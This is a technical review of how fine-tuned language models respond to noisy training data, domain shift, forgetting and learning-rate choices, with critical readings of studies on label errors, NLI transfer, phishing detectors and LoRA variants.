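Real labelling errors seem to fall between the two kinds. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-option questions, it chose the plausible wrong option. Khan and Misri estimate that having 3.5% of training labels wrong would lower performance by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Their evidence comes entirely from labels written by language models, and human annotators may make different mistakes.

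Accuracy also doesn't always show all the damage from label errors. With 10% random errors, Laya's accuracy barely changed (95% interval for the change −1.7 to +1.4 points). But the average probability it stated for its choices went from 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels to 4.6 points below with the errors. Some of this shift may come from the calibration step at the end of training, which used some of the corrupted examples.

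Wrong labels do more harm than missing examples. In the 20% runs, 548 labels were wrong and 2,270 were right. With random errors, the model did about as well as one trained on 1,100 clean examples, and with plausible errors, about as well as one trained on 455. These equivalents are rough because they come from single runs and a fitted curve. Since 2,108 clean examples were enough to reach 87.0%, finding and deleting the mislabelled examples should recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

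### Wrong answers in longer responses

A paragraph of advice or a piece of code can be wrong in obvious or subtle ways. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in finance, health, law and programming, varying the share of correct examples from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off.

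The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts of bad data. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong answers dramatically degrade performance in the domain, but according to the results section, the effect is insignificant. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens fits the second statement better.

The design also lacks a model tuned only on correct answers. The plots use the untuned GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data, so the gap between that point and the others combines the effects of wrong answers and of fine-tuning itself. Untuned GPT-4o already got 96% to 100% of the test questions right, as graded by a language model, so even fine-tuning on perfect data might have shown no benefit. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably advise against unnecessary fine-tuning in such cases, but their experiment cannot show how much bad data is tolerable where fine-tuning is needed.

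Training examples for reasoning tasks often contain worked steps as well as a final answer, and either can be wrong. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired incorrect steps with correct final answers. Models trained on these examples gave final answers at least as good as those of models trained on correct steps, but they wrote worse steps, which checking only the final answers would not reveal.

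Other studies kept responses whose final answer was wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a model could learn more from a stronger model's reasoning with wrong final answers than from correct reasoning written by people. The two training sets differed in who wrote them as well as in correctness, and the paper attributes the result to the stronger model's text being closer to what the trained model would write. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that 1,000 unfiltered responses worked better than the 421 with correct answers. The filtered set was smaller and had lost many of the long responses to hard problems. A fairer test would compare 421 correct responses with 421 unfiltered ones.

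By contrast, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) got the best accuracy in every category by training only on reasoning that led to correct answers. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and then tested it for social bias. A response with a wrong final answer can evidently still be useful for training, but these studies do not show that wrong answers are harmless in general.

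### Fewer examples and different samples

Khan and Misri also trained Laya on smaller parts of their clean data. Accuracy was 74.3% with 143 examples, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. The benefit of more data can level off early, as it did in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* after 40% of the reasoning examples.

In tests of scarcity, if every model goes through its data four times, a smaller dataset also means fewer weight updates. Laya got 12 updates with 143 examples and 160 with the full set. When Khan and Misri raised the small set to 162 updates, accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 76.2%, which closed 15% of the accuracy gap to the full set. The shortage of examples therefore seems to matter more than the shortage of updates, although this was one run and the gain was not statistically significant.

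Small datasets also make the result depend more on which examples they contain. Two runs on different samples of 564 examples scored 78.7% and 80.9%, while four runs on the full set scored 86.8% or 86.9%. The two small runs differed in both sample and training seed, so the gap between them could come from either or both. Researchers can isolate the effect of the sample by drawing several samples and training on each with the same seed.

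### Garbled instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) altered training instructions but left the desired responses intact. They fine-tuned a small and a large base model from each of the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families on 122,806 examples, with the instruction altered in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. They used six kinds of alteration, which were removing function words such as "the", or deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They tested the models on both original and altered instructions, so the study provides all four scores.

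Training on garbled instructions did little or no harm to scores on clean tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 70B scored 78.6% after training on altered instructions only and 78.1% after training on clean ones. In a separate experiment with Llama 8B, even shuffling all the words in every instruction did not lower the scores. The accompanying text and the response are often enough to identify the task.

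Some of this tolerance is less impressive than it looks. Llama 8B scored 65.8% on MMLU both before and after fine-tuning on clean instructions, so its MMLU score cannot be used to measure how much of the benefit of fine-tuning would be lost with bad data.

The next table gives scores when every test instruction was altered. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on altered |
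|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen 7B | BBH | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama 8B | BBH | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 72B | MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 72B | BBH | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 70B | MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 70B | BBH | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Training on altered instructions helped in seven of the eight rows, but usually by less than a point. The largest gain, 3.2 points for Qwen 7B on BBH, recovered only part of what the model had lost when fine-tuned on clean instructions.

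Chance could account for many of these differences. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these are 0.0 for every model on unaltered MMLU questions, so they probably tested each trained model three times rather than training it three times. As the share of altered training instructions rose, Llama 8B's score on unaltered BBH went from 63.0 to 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2. Altering more instructions is unlikely to raise the score, lower it and then raise it again, so scores from single training runs may easily differ by three points by chance.

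Some of the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, look wrong. Qwen 7B, tuned on clean instructions, scores 80.6% on the original questions, 12.6% when a quarter of the instructions are altered and 44.6% when all of them are. Altering a quarter of the questions should lower accuracy by at most 25 points if the rest stay the same, so the scores for partly altered tests cannot be ordinary accuracies over all the questions.

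### Code models trained on altered task descriptions

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for models that write programs. They used five models, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, and 30,087 training examples. They altered the task descriptions with typing errors, synonyms and rephrasings such as a change of tense. The table gives average Pass@1 on 161 Python tasks. Pass@1 is the percentage of tasks for which the model's first program passes the tests.

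| Training data | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2% |
| Clean | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8% |
| Altered | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean data raised the score on altered tasks by 20.1 points. Altering the training data as well added another 0.5 points, equivalent to less than one of the 161 tasks, and lowered the score on the original tasks by 1.0 point. Liu and colleagues emphasise the relative drop, the percentage by which the score falls from the original tasks to the altered ones, which makes the benefit look larger. For StarCoderBase-1B, the relative drop shrank from 16.0% to 12.4%, although the score fell on both the original tasks (21.3 to 20.2) and the altered ones (17.9 to 17.7).

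The average gain also depends on one model. CodeLlama, tested at two precisions, improved by 3.9 and 1.7 points on altered tasks. Three of the other models changed by 0.4 points or less. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the five models, lost 1.5 points on the original tasks and 2.8 on the altered ones. Someone tuning a CodeLlama model has a reason to try altered training data, but the evidence is weak for the other models.

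Liu and colleagues recommend altering 50% to 70% of the training examples, although robustness did not rise steadily with the share altered. For four of the six model versions, doubling the dataset reduced the relative drop, but tripling it brought little or no further benefit. Since there were only 30,087 original examples, the larger datasets must contain the same tasks in several altered forms. The results therefore reflect the effect of adding variants, which may be smaller than the effect of adding tasks.

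### Predicting the result from the data

If the quality of a dataset largely determines the result of fine-tuning, that result should be predictable without training the model. *TuneAhead* tested this with its more than 1,300 dataset versions. Its predictor estimated accuracy on MMLU with a typical error of 3.5 points, using only properties such as the number of examples, the share of near-duplicates and how predictable the text was for the base model. The reported fit implies that the actual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the data properties accounted for most of the variation. Adding measurements from the first 100 steps of training cut the error to 1.5 points.

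These figures are for new versions of familiar datasets, because the training and test cases came from the same public sources. A dataset from elsewhere could be harder to predict. The dataset versions differed in size and subject matter as well as in label errors, so the predictor's accuracy does not show by how many points a given share of wrong labels lowers performance.

Near-duplicates and unusual examples were the data properties most strongly linked to poor results. When *TuneAhead* removed both from one dataset, the score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. But the second run also used a lower learning rate and different optimiser settings, which can change how good a dataset appears, so the cleaner data may not explain all of the improvement.

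## Cross-domain robustness: tests on text from another source

To test cross-domain robustness, researchers fine-tune a model on text from one source and test it on text from another without further training. The sources might be product reviews and news articles, or the records of two hospitals. Medical researchers call the hospital version external validation. The task and its labels have to stay the same, because otherwise the score also depends on how similar the two tasks are.

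### The matrix of scores

With several sources, researchers can tune one model on each source and test each model on every source. The results form a matrix in which S(A, B) is the score of the model tuned on A and tested on B. The in-domain scores lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with percentage accuracies.

| Tuned on | Reviews | News | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 92 | 81 | 74 |
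| News | 85 | 83 | 70 |
| Forum posts | 88 | 79 | 72 |

The transfer drop from A to B is S(A, A) − S(A, B), which from reviews to news is 92 − 81 = 11 points. Some papers instead report the ratio of the out-of-domain score to the in-domain score, here 81/92, or 0.88. This ratio can make a model look more robust than it is because it ignores the score that guessing would achieve. If guessing scores 50%, the model's advantage over guessing falls from 42 points to 31, a ratio of 0.74.

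Forum posts are hard, and no model gets more than 74% of them right. This makes the model tuned on them look the most robust by either measure, since its accuracy is 16 points higher on reviews and 7 points higher on news than on forum posts. On reviews, it is still 4 points behind the model tuned on reviews.

### Separating a hard target from poor transfer

Calderon and colleagues call the shortfall from a model tuned on B the target drop, S(B, B) − S(A, B). The two drops differ by the gap between the in-domain scores:

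S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(B, B) − S(A, B)] + [S(A, A) − S(B, B)]

From reviews to forum posts, the transfer drop is 18 (−2 + 20), the largest in the example. The target drop is −2, so the model tuned on reviews does better on forum posts than the model tuned on forum posts. In the other direction, the transfer drop is −16 and the target drop is 4, so the model tuned on forum posts does worse on reviews than the model tuned on reviews. Someone who looked only at transfer drops would worry about the reviews model instead of the forum-post model.

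Both drops average 2.8 points over the six off-diagonal cells. The averages match because every in-domain score enters each one equally often. The choice of drop therefore matters most when researchers test only a few pairs, especially when they pick a test set designed to be hard.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains in seven tasks. RoBERTa-large lost 23.9 points on average when judging opinions about one feature of a product, but only 0.3 points when answering questions. For fine-tuned models, the score on a new (target) domain had a correlation of at least 0.68 with the target's in-domain score in five of the seven tasks, while its correlation with the source's in-domain score never exceeded 0.31. A small labelled sample from the new domain is therefore likely to be more informative than a high score on the old one.

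Differences in difficulty can also cause poor transfer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models transferred less well as the gap in difficulty between training and test data grew, whether the test data was harder or easier. Subtracting the difference between in-domain scores does not remove this effect.

Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. *TSM-Bench* (2026) reports results for mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, tuned to detect machine-written text. After tuning on English text from Wikipedia editing tasks, the model averaged 89.7% across all test sets, including text from its training source. After tuning on generic machine-written text, it scored no more than 73.3% on the editing tasks.

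Results from *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested dialogue systems for fashion and furniture, show why the target drop is useful. A model with 8 billion parameters, tuned on fashion, scored 21% on fashion and 22% on furniture, a transfer drop of −1 point. The same model tuned on furniture scored 25% on furniture, so the target drop is 3 points. BART, an older and smaller model, fell from 19% to 10%, with a target drop of 5 points.

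### Comparing with the untuned model

Researchers often have too little labelled data from B to tune a model on it, but they can still test the untuned base model on B, which requires only a test set. Comparing its score with the tuned model's shows whether tuning on A helped on B. In the example, tuning on reviews raised the news score by 3 points if the base model scores 78% on news, but lowered it by 3 points if the base model scores 84%.

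Results of this comparison vary. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) tested small tuned models on six Italian medical datasets that were not used in training. The models still beat their untuned versions, but by much less than on the datasets they were trained on. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, for grading text, large untuned models were preferable to models tuned on data from another domain. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over between mathematics and code, but there was little evidence that they transferred to less structured subjects.

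A stronger general model can be a better choice than either version of a small one. In the sentiment tests by Calderon and colleagues, the best fine-tuned model scored 95.5 in-domain and 91.7 across domains, while GPT-4, with four examples in its prompt, scored 95.2 and 94.7. The fine-tuned model's 0.3-point lead disappeared when the domain changed, and general models have improved a great deal since then.

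### Early cross-dataset tests with BERT

Some of the first such matrices for fine-tuned language models date from 2019. In *MML*, Malkiel and Wolf (2019) fine-tuned BERT-Large on several datasets and tested each model on the other datasets. The task in RTE, MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, while the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

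| Tuned on | RTE | MNLI | SNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.4 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 52.8 |
| MNLI | 76.9 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 51.1 |
| QNLI | 48.7 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 94.0 |

On RTE, the model tuned on MNLI beat the one tuned on RTE by 6.5 points. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 392,000, so the amount of data probably mattered more than its source. A model tuned on a small target dataset is therefore a weak baseline.

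Models tuned on RTE or MNLI did little better than guessing on QNLI. This reflects a change of task more than a failure across domains, because QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question. The RTE model's scores of 69% to 70% are also less impressive than they look. MNLI and SNLI have three labels, and Malkiel and Wolf merged two of them into "not entailed" to test two-label models. If the three labels were equally common, always answering "not entailed" would score 67%. The 86.6% on the diagonal matches the score they give elsewhere for the original three-label task, so subtracting the other scores from it may mix two-label and three-label accuracy.

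*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) contains a cleaner comparison, which uses the smaller BERT-base. Tuned on SNLI, the model scored 90.4% there and 75.5% on MultiNLI (another name for MNLI), a transfer drop of 14.9 points. Tuned on MultiNLI, it scored 84.0% there and 80.4% on SNLI, a transfer drop of 3.6 points. Most of MultiNLI's apparent advantage as a training set comes from SNLI being an easier test. Comparing each model with the one tuned on the target dataset gives target drops of 8.5 points for the SNLI model and 10.0 for the MultiNLI model, which reverses the order.

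### Seven other test sets for one task

A model that transfers well to one new source may not transfer well to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on either SNLI or MNLI, using LoRA and at most 128 examples, and tested each model on seven other datasets. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, for the largest model from each family after tuning on SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

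| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS, so the ranking in a paper that used only one of these test sets would depend on which one it used. Both models do well on MNLI, the test set that most resembles SNLI, so a researcher who tested only on MNLI would miss OPT's failure on PAWS.

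Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether a checkpoint that does unusually well on one new dataset tends to do well on another. They predicted each checkpoint's score on a new dataset from its in-domain score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. They correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the same pair could have opposite signs for different models. Some of the strong correlations may be due to chance, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run resemble each other. Even so, the scores in the table show that a single out-of-domain test can mislead.

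### The phishing study

Email filters regularly receive messages unlike those in their training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) investigated why models tuned to detect phishing fail on such messages. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the fixed weights at 4-bit precision.

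The emails came from three sources. About 33,700 were from the energy company Enron in the early 2000s, about 6,600 were from SpamAssassin, a varied collection that includes mailing lists, newsletters and personal messages, and over 18,600 were from a collection dating from around 2020. For each base model, Bobe and colleagues trained a "specialist" on Enron only and a "generalist" on all three sources. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over the spam and legitimate labels and weighted by how common each label is.

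| Model | Enron: untuned | Enron: specialist | Combined: untuned | Combined: generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.1 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma | 47.1 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 91.3 |
| Mistral | 47.8 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |

The study design included testing both versions on each source separately, which would have given the transfer drops. The paper reports only the specialist's score on Enron and the generalist's score on the combined emails, both in-domain. It reports no score for a tuned model on a source absent from the model's training data, so it does not measure the failure it sets out to explain.

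Llama scored 78.3 as a specialist and 66.5 as a generalist, and Bobe and colleagues conclude from this drop that it failed to generalise. But the two scores come from different training data and different test data, and tuning raised Llama's score on the combined emails by 7.7 points. To find out whether the mixed training data harmed Llama, they would have to compare the specialist and the generalist on the same emails.

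Gemma's results are even harder to interpret. Its generalist was 91.3% accurate overall. If the combined test set mirrors the sizes of the three collections, about 60% of it comes from Enron, so the generalist must have been at least 85% accurate on the Enron emails. The specialist, trained only on Enron, was 64.1% accurate on them. The generalist's extra training emails may have helped a great deal, or the specialist's training run may have gone wrong. Bobe and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all three models and report no repeated runs for these comparisons, so differences between the architectures could also come from the settings or from chance.

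They also trained generalists to write out their reasons before giving a label. They conclude that only Mistral clearly benefited, although its F1 score fell from 83.8 to 75.7. Llama's F1 score rose to 72.7, while its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 57.2%.

### How much of the email data is mislabelled

The study's best-known finding is that 22% of the labels in the recent collection and 17% of those in Enron may be wrong. Bobe and colleagues used Gemma's generalist as an auditor and counted the emails where it disagreed with the label and was more than 91% confident. The same check flagged 1% of SpamAssassin. They warn that these are only potential errors, since no person checked them all, but in their conclusion they treat the figures as actual label noise.

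The true rate is probably lower. Under the same assumption about the combined test set, the generalist disagreed with only 8.7% of the held-out labels at any level of confidence, so it should not disagree confidently with 18% of all the emails, most of which it had seen in training. All the flagged emails were labelled "legitimate". Roughly half of the Enron emails are legitimate, so the auditor must have classified about a third of the legitimate ones as spam, which is implausible for a company's ordinary mail.

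Some labels are certainly wrong. Bobe and colleagues found an obvious advance-fee scam labelled as legitimate. They also describe the recent collection as entirely phishing, although the audit flagged 4,038 of its emails that were labelled "legitimate". For comparison, *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) counted 12,477 conflicting labels in a collection of 365,448 emails, or 3.4%. That is not an estimate of all errors either, because it misses wrong labels that don't conflict with another label.

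### What the diagnosis can show

To explain Gemma's mistakes, Bobe and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It compares the model's output with and without the word and averages the difference over many combinations of the other words. In a security newsletter that Gemma wrongly classed as legitimate, "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers conclude that Gemma had learned to treat a formal, corporate style as a sign of legitimacy.

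This is a plausible explanation. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) found that a simpler classifier treated "enron", "vince" and "houston" as strong signs of a legitimate email, though these words would be useless at any other company. But SHAP explains individual predictions, and Bobe and colleagues chose the examples by hand. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their audit, in which the same model called thousands of legitimate Enron emails spam. They could test it by rewriting the same emails in formal and informal styles and counting how often the prediction changed.

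They make a stronger claim about the attention heads, the components that determine which words influence each other inside the model. One head linked generic greetings to calls for action, and another linked the parts of a suspicious web address. They describe this as direct causal evidence that fine-tuning reshaped the model. But the heatmaps compare different emails in the tuned model, which cannot show what fine-tuning changed. That would require the same heatmaps from the untuned model. To show that a head matters, one would also have to disable it and see whether the predictions change.

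The missing cross-source test is simple to run. In a leave-one-source-out test, researchers train on all sources except one and test on the one left out. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) did this with classifiers based on word lists and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious email above a random legitimate one. For one classifier, it averaged 0.71 on unseen sources, close to the 0.73 from an ordinary random split. Yet accuracy on one phishing-only source was just 29%, because the cut-off score for calling an email malicious did not carry over as the ranking did. Resetting the cut-off with a few labelled emails from the new source could improve such a filter, but whether the same is true of a tuned language model needs checking.

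### Forgetting earlier abilities

A tuned model may do well on its own task and still lose abilities that the base model had, so testing it only on that task can miss the loss. Researchers call this loss forgetting and measure it as the base model's score minus the tuned model's score on material unrelated to the tuning. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) adapted a translation model to a specialised domain in seven ways. On general text, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 33.9 to between 7.0 and 15.1.

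In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) measured forgetting for six PEFT methods and reviewed how other researchers compare such methods. The six are LoRA, three of its variants (DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA), and two methods that multiply the weights by rotations or reflections (OFT and HRA). DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, PiSSA starts from the largest components of each weight matrix, and MiLoRA starts from the smallest.

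They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics examples, using three sizes of added module, five learning rates and three seeds. For each method and size, they chose the learning rate with the best accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 problems. They then tested the models on GSM8K and on 200 Wikipedia documents. On the documents, they calculated the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Forgetting is the rise in this loss:

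forgetting = loss of tuned model − loss of base model

A rise of 0.05 means the model gives the right token about 5% less probability on average (using the geometric mean). The table shows results for the largest modules, with forgetting multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: forgetting | Llama: accuracy | Llama: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 83.7 | 3.8 | 71.9 | 48.6 |
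| DoRA | 83.1 | 4.8 | 72.0 | 51.2 |
| PiSSA | 83.2 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| MiLoRA | 83.7 | 8.3 | 70.7 | 94.2 |
| OFT | 83.5 | 8.8 | 71.8 | 36.6 |
| HRA | 83.2 | 3.8 | 71.0 | 98.8 |

On Qwen, the best and worst methods differ in accuracy by 0.6 points, about what chance could produce, but PiSSA forgets almost three times as much as LoRA. Llama forgets far more than Qwen with every method, so the base model affects forgetting more than the choice of method does in these results.

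LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of the 12 settings, which also include programming and image generation, but the learning rate complicates this result. On Qwen, the rate selected for LoRA was a hundred times higher with the smallest modules than with the medium ones, and forgetting was 23.7 instead of 2.0, although accuracy was nearly the same. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal learning rates. PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 39 complete comparisons on the two language tasks, so this is their firmest finding about an individual method.

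More forgetting sometimes, but not always, came with a better score on the task. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, PiSSA raised Llama's score from 31.7% to 40.5% and LoRA raised it to 37.0%, but PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA. On a second set of programming problems, LoRA scored slightly higher than PiSSA.

Li and colleagues then tried to undo the forgetting by splitting each tuned weight matrix into components and restoring the largest ones to their original directions. This reduced forgetting for all six methods. For LoRA, it removed most of the forgetting on Qwen and lowered accuracy by one point, but on Llama it removed only about half and lowered accuracy by 27 points. Learning and forgetting evidently depended on many of the same components in Llama, so the repair is not generally usable.

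Loss on Wikipedia text measures only some of a model's earlier abilities, and it could rise only slightly on average even if the model became much worse at a particular skill, such as translation. In the image experiments, which covered 28 objects, LoRA changed unrelated images less than OFT did at every module size, but OFT did better on prediction error for a fixed set of images at three of the four sizes. Papers that claim one method forgets less than another therefore need to state which material and measure they used.

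## Hyperparameter robustness: learning rates, other settings and random seeds

The learning rate complicated the earlier comparison of forgetting, and it can also change which method looks more accurate. Researchers test hyperparameter robustness by training the same model on the same data with different settings. They also need to repeat runs with new random seeds to separate the effect of the settings from chance.

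### What the settings do

Training adjusts the weights θ in many small updates. Each update uses the gradient g of the loss to move the weights downhill:

new θ = θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. If it is too low, training ends before the model has learned the task. If it is too high, each step overshoots, and the model can start writing gibberish. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient g for each weight, but η still controls the overall step size.

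The batch size b is the number of training examples in each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. With N examples and E epochs, the model gets about EN/b updates. For 1,000 examples, three epochs at batch size 128 give 23 updates, while 15 epochs at batch size 64 give 234.

A higher LoRA rank allows more complicated changes to the model's weights. Raising LoRA's scaling constant α has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a learning rate copied from another paper may be unsuitable if that paper used a different α.

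### Sweeps and three ways to read them

In a sweep, researchers train a model at each of several values of a setting and compare the scores. They usually space learning rates by a constant factor, such as 2 or 10. Ideally they choose the best value on separate validation examples and use the test set only once, since the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Each added setting multiplies the number of runs, so most sweeps vary only one or two. Thirteen learning rates, three batch sizes and seven ranks take 273 runs per method.

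Three measures summarise a sweep over learning rates:

- The best score is the highest score at any rate.
- The spread is the best score minus the lowest.
- The width is the highest rate that scores within one point of the best, divided by the lowest such rate.

Here is an invented example with two methods and three learning rates.

| Method | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 64 |
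| B | 65 | 66 | 61 |

A paper that trained both methods at 0.00001 would report that B wins by five points, while one that trained them at 0.001 would report that A wins by three. Both methods have a best score of 66, so neither paper would have shown that one method can reach a higher score than the other. The spreads are also similar, at 6 for A and 5 for B, but the width is 1 for A and 10 for B because B also does well at the lowest rate. Someone who has to guess the rate is therefore more likely to get a good result with B.

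The spread depends heavily on where the sweep ends, because adding one learning rate high enough to break training makes the spread very large for any method. The width does not depend on where the sweep ends, as long as the sweep extends past the good rates on both sides.

### Ten LoRA methods with tuned learning rates

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares plain LoRA with nine variants. PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and Init[AB] change the starting values of A and B. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the form of the correction, and LoFT changes the optimiser. Earlier papers had reported large gains for some of these variants, including about 10% for PiSSA on GSM8K and 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions. But most of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues checked had kept the learning rate fixed.

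The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and covered mathematics, commonsense reasoning, programming and instruction following. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. The measures below come from the full scores for five of the methods at 13 learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.002.

| Method | Best score | Best rate | Spread | Spread without the highest rate | Width |
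|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49.60 | 0.0002 | 48.3 | 28.1 | 10 |
| DoRA | 49.45 | 0.00011 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 10 |
| Init[AB] | 49.29 | 0.00011 | 48.4 | 15.9 | 10 |
| MiLoRA | 49.17 | 0.000063 | 39.7 | 15.6 | 18 |
| PiSSA | 49.43 | 0.00002 | 32.1 | 22.3 | 5.6 |

PiSSA has the smallest spread over the full sweep, which suggests it is robust to the learning rate, but it also has the smallest width, which suggests it is sensitive to it. Excluding the highest learning rate makes its spread the second largest. Width is the better guide here, and it favours MiLoRA.

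A comparison of PiSSA and LoRA at a single learning rate could have shown either method ahead. PiSSA beats LoRA by 20 points at a rate of 0.0000036 and by 1.1 points at 0.00002, but loses by 5.8 points at 0.0002.

Each score is an average over three runs, and near the best learning rates the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 to 0.4 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of ten equally good methods would differ by nearly half a point by chance alone. Some of the 0.84-point gap may reflect real differences, but they are too small to matter much in practice.

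There is less evidence for other combinations of model and task. Lee and colleagues tested all ten methods on only one other combination, Gemma on commonsense questions, where their best scores were also similar, at around 37%. Most other experiments compared LoRA with four variants. On mathematics, the methods' best scores differed by 0.52 points for Gemma, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. On programming, they differed by 1.75 points for Llama-2-7B. When Lee and colleagues varied the rank on Gemma, the largest gap was 2.15 points, slightly above the "1–2%" in their abstract.

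With a batch size of 128, LoRA came last of the five methods on the Llama-2-7B programming task, 1.75 points behind Init[AB]. Its deficit shrinks to 0.9 points if each method may also use a batch size of 16. The Llama experiments used single runs, so even the larger gap could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that another variant, LoRA-One, reportedly beat LoRA by about 2% after a proper sweep. Their results support using plain LoRA as a default but do not rule out that some variant can help.

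For instruction following, the comparison covered only LoRA and DoRA. Both scored between 26.4% and 28.2% at six learning rates, the highest more than 300 times the lowest. Scores this similar would normally suggest great robustness, but they could also mean that training barely changed the model. Reporting the untuned model's score would show which explanation is right.

### How the other settings shift the best rate

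The learning rate mattered more than the batch size. When Lee and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and varied the batch size, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% with Gemma on mathematics. When they instead varied the learning rate at each of three batch sizes, it reached about 20.6% every time.

The best learning rate for LoRA increased by a factor of 5.6, from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128. The best rate at rank 4 was also 5.6 times that at rank 256. Increasing the amount of data from 5,000 to 395,000 examples had a smaller effect, lowering the best rate by a factor of 3.1.

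These shifts can distort tests of other settings. Researchers who raise the rank but keep the learning rate that suited a low rank may wrongly conclude that a higher rank does not help. In the Gemma and Llama-2-7B experiments, scores generally rose with rank for all five methods once each rank had its own learning rate. The order of the methods also changed with rank. On Gemma's mathematics task, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256. A comparison of best scores at one rank may therefore not hold at other ranks.

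### Why methods need different learning rates

Lee and colleagues explain the different best rates by the curvature of the loss. Consider a single weight θ with loss ½λ(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λ(θ − θ*), so one update changes the distance from θ* as follows:

new distance = (1 − ηλ) × old distance

With a learning rate η of 1/λ, the weight reaches its best value in one step. With η above 2/λ, each step moves the weight further from that value and training diverges. This limit is 0.2 when λ is 10 and 0.02 when λ is 100. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and the largest curvature sets the limit, so the best learning rate should be roughly inversely proportional to it.

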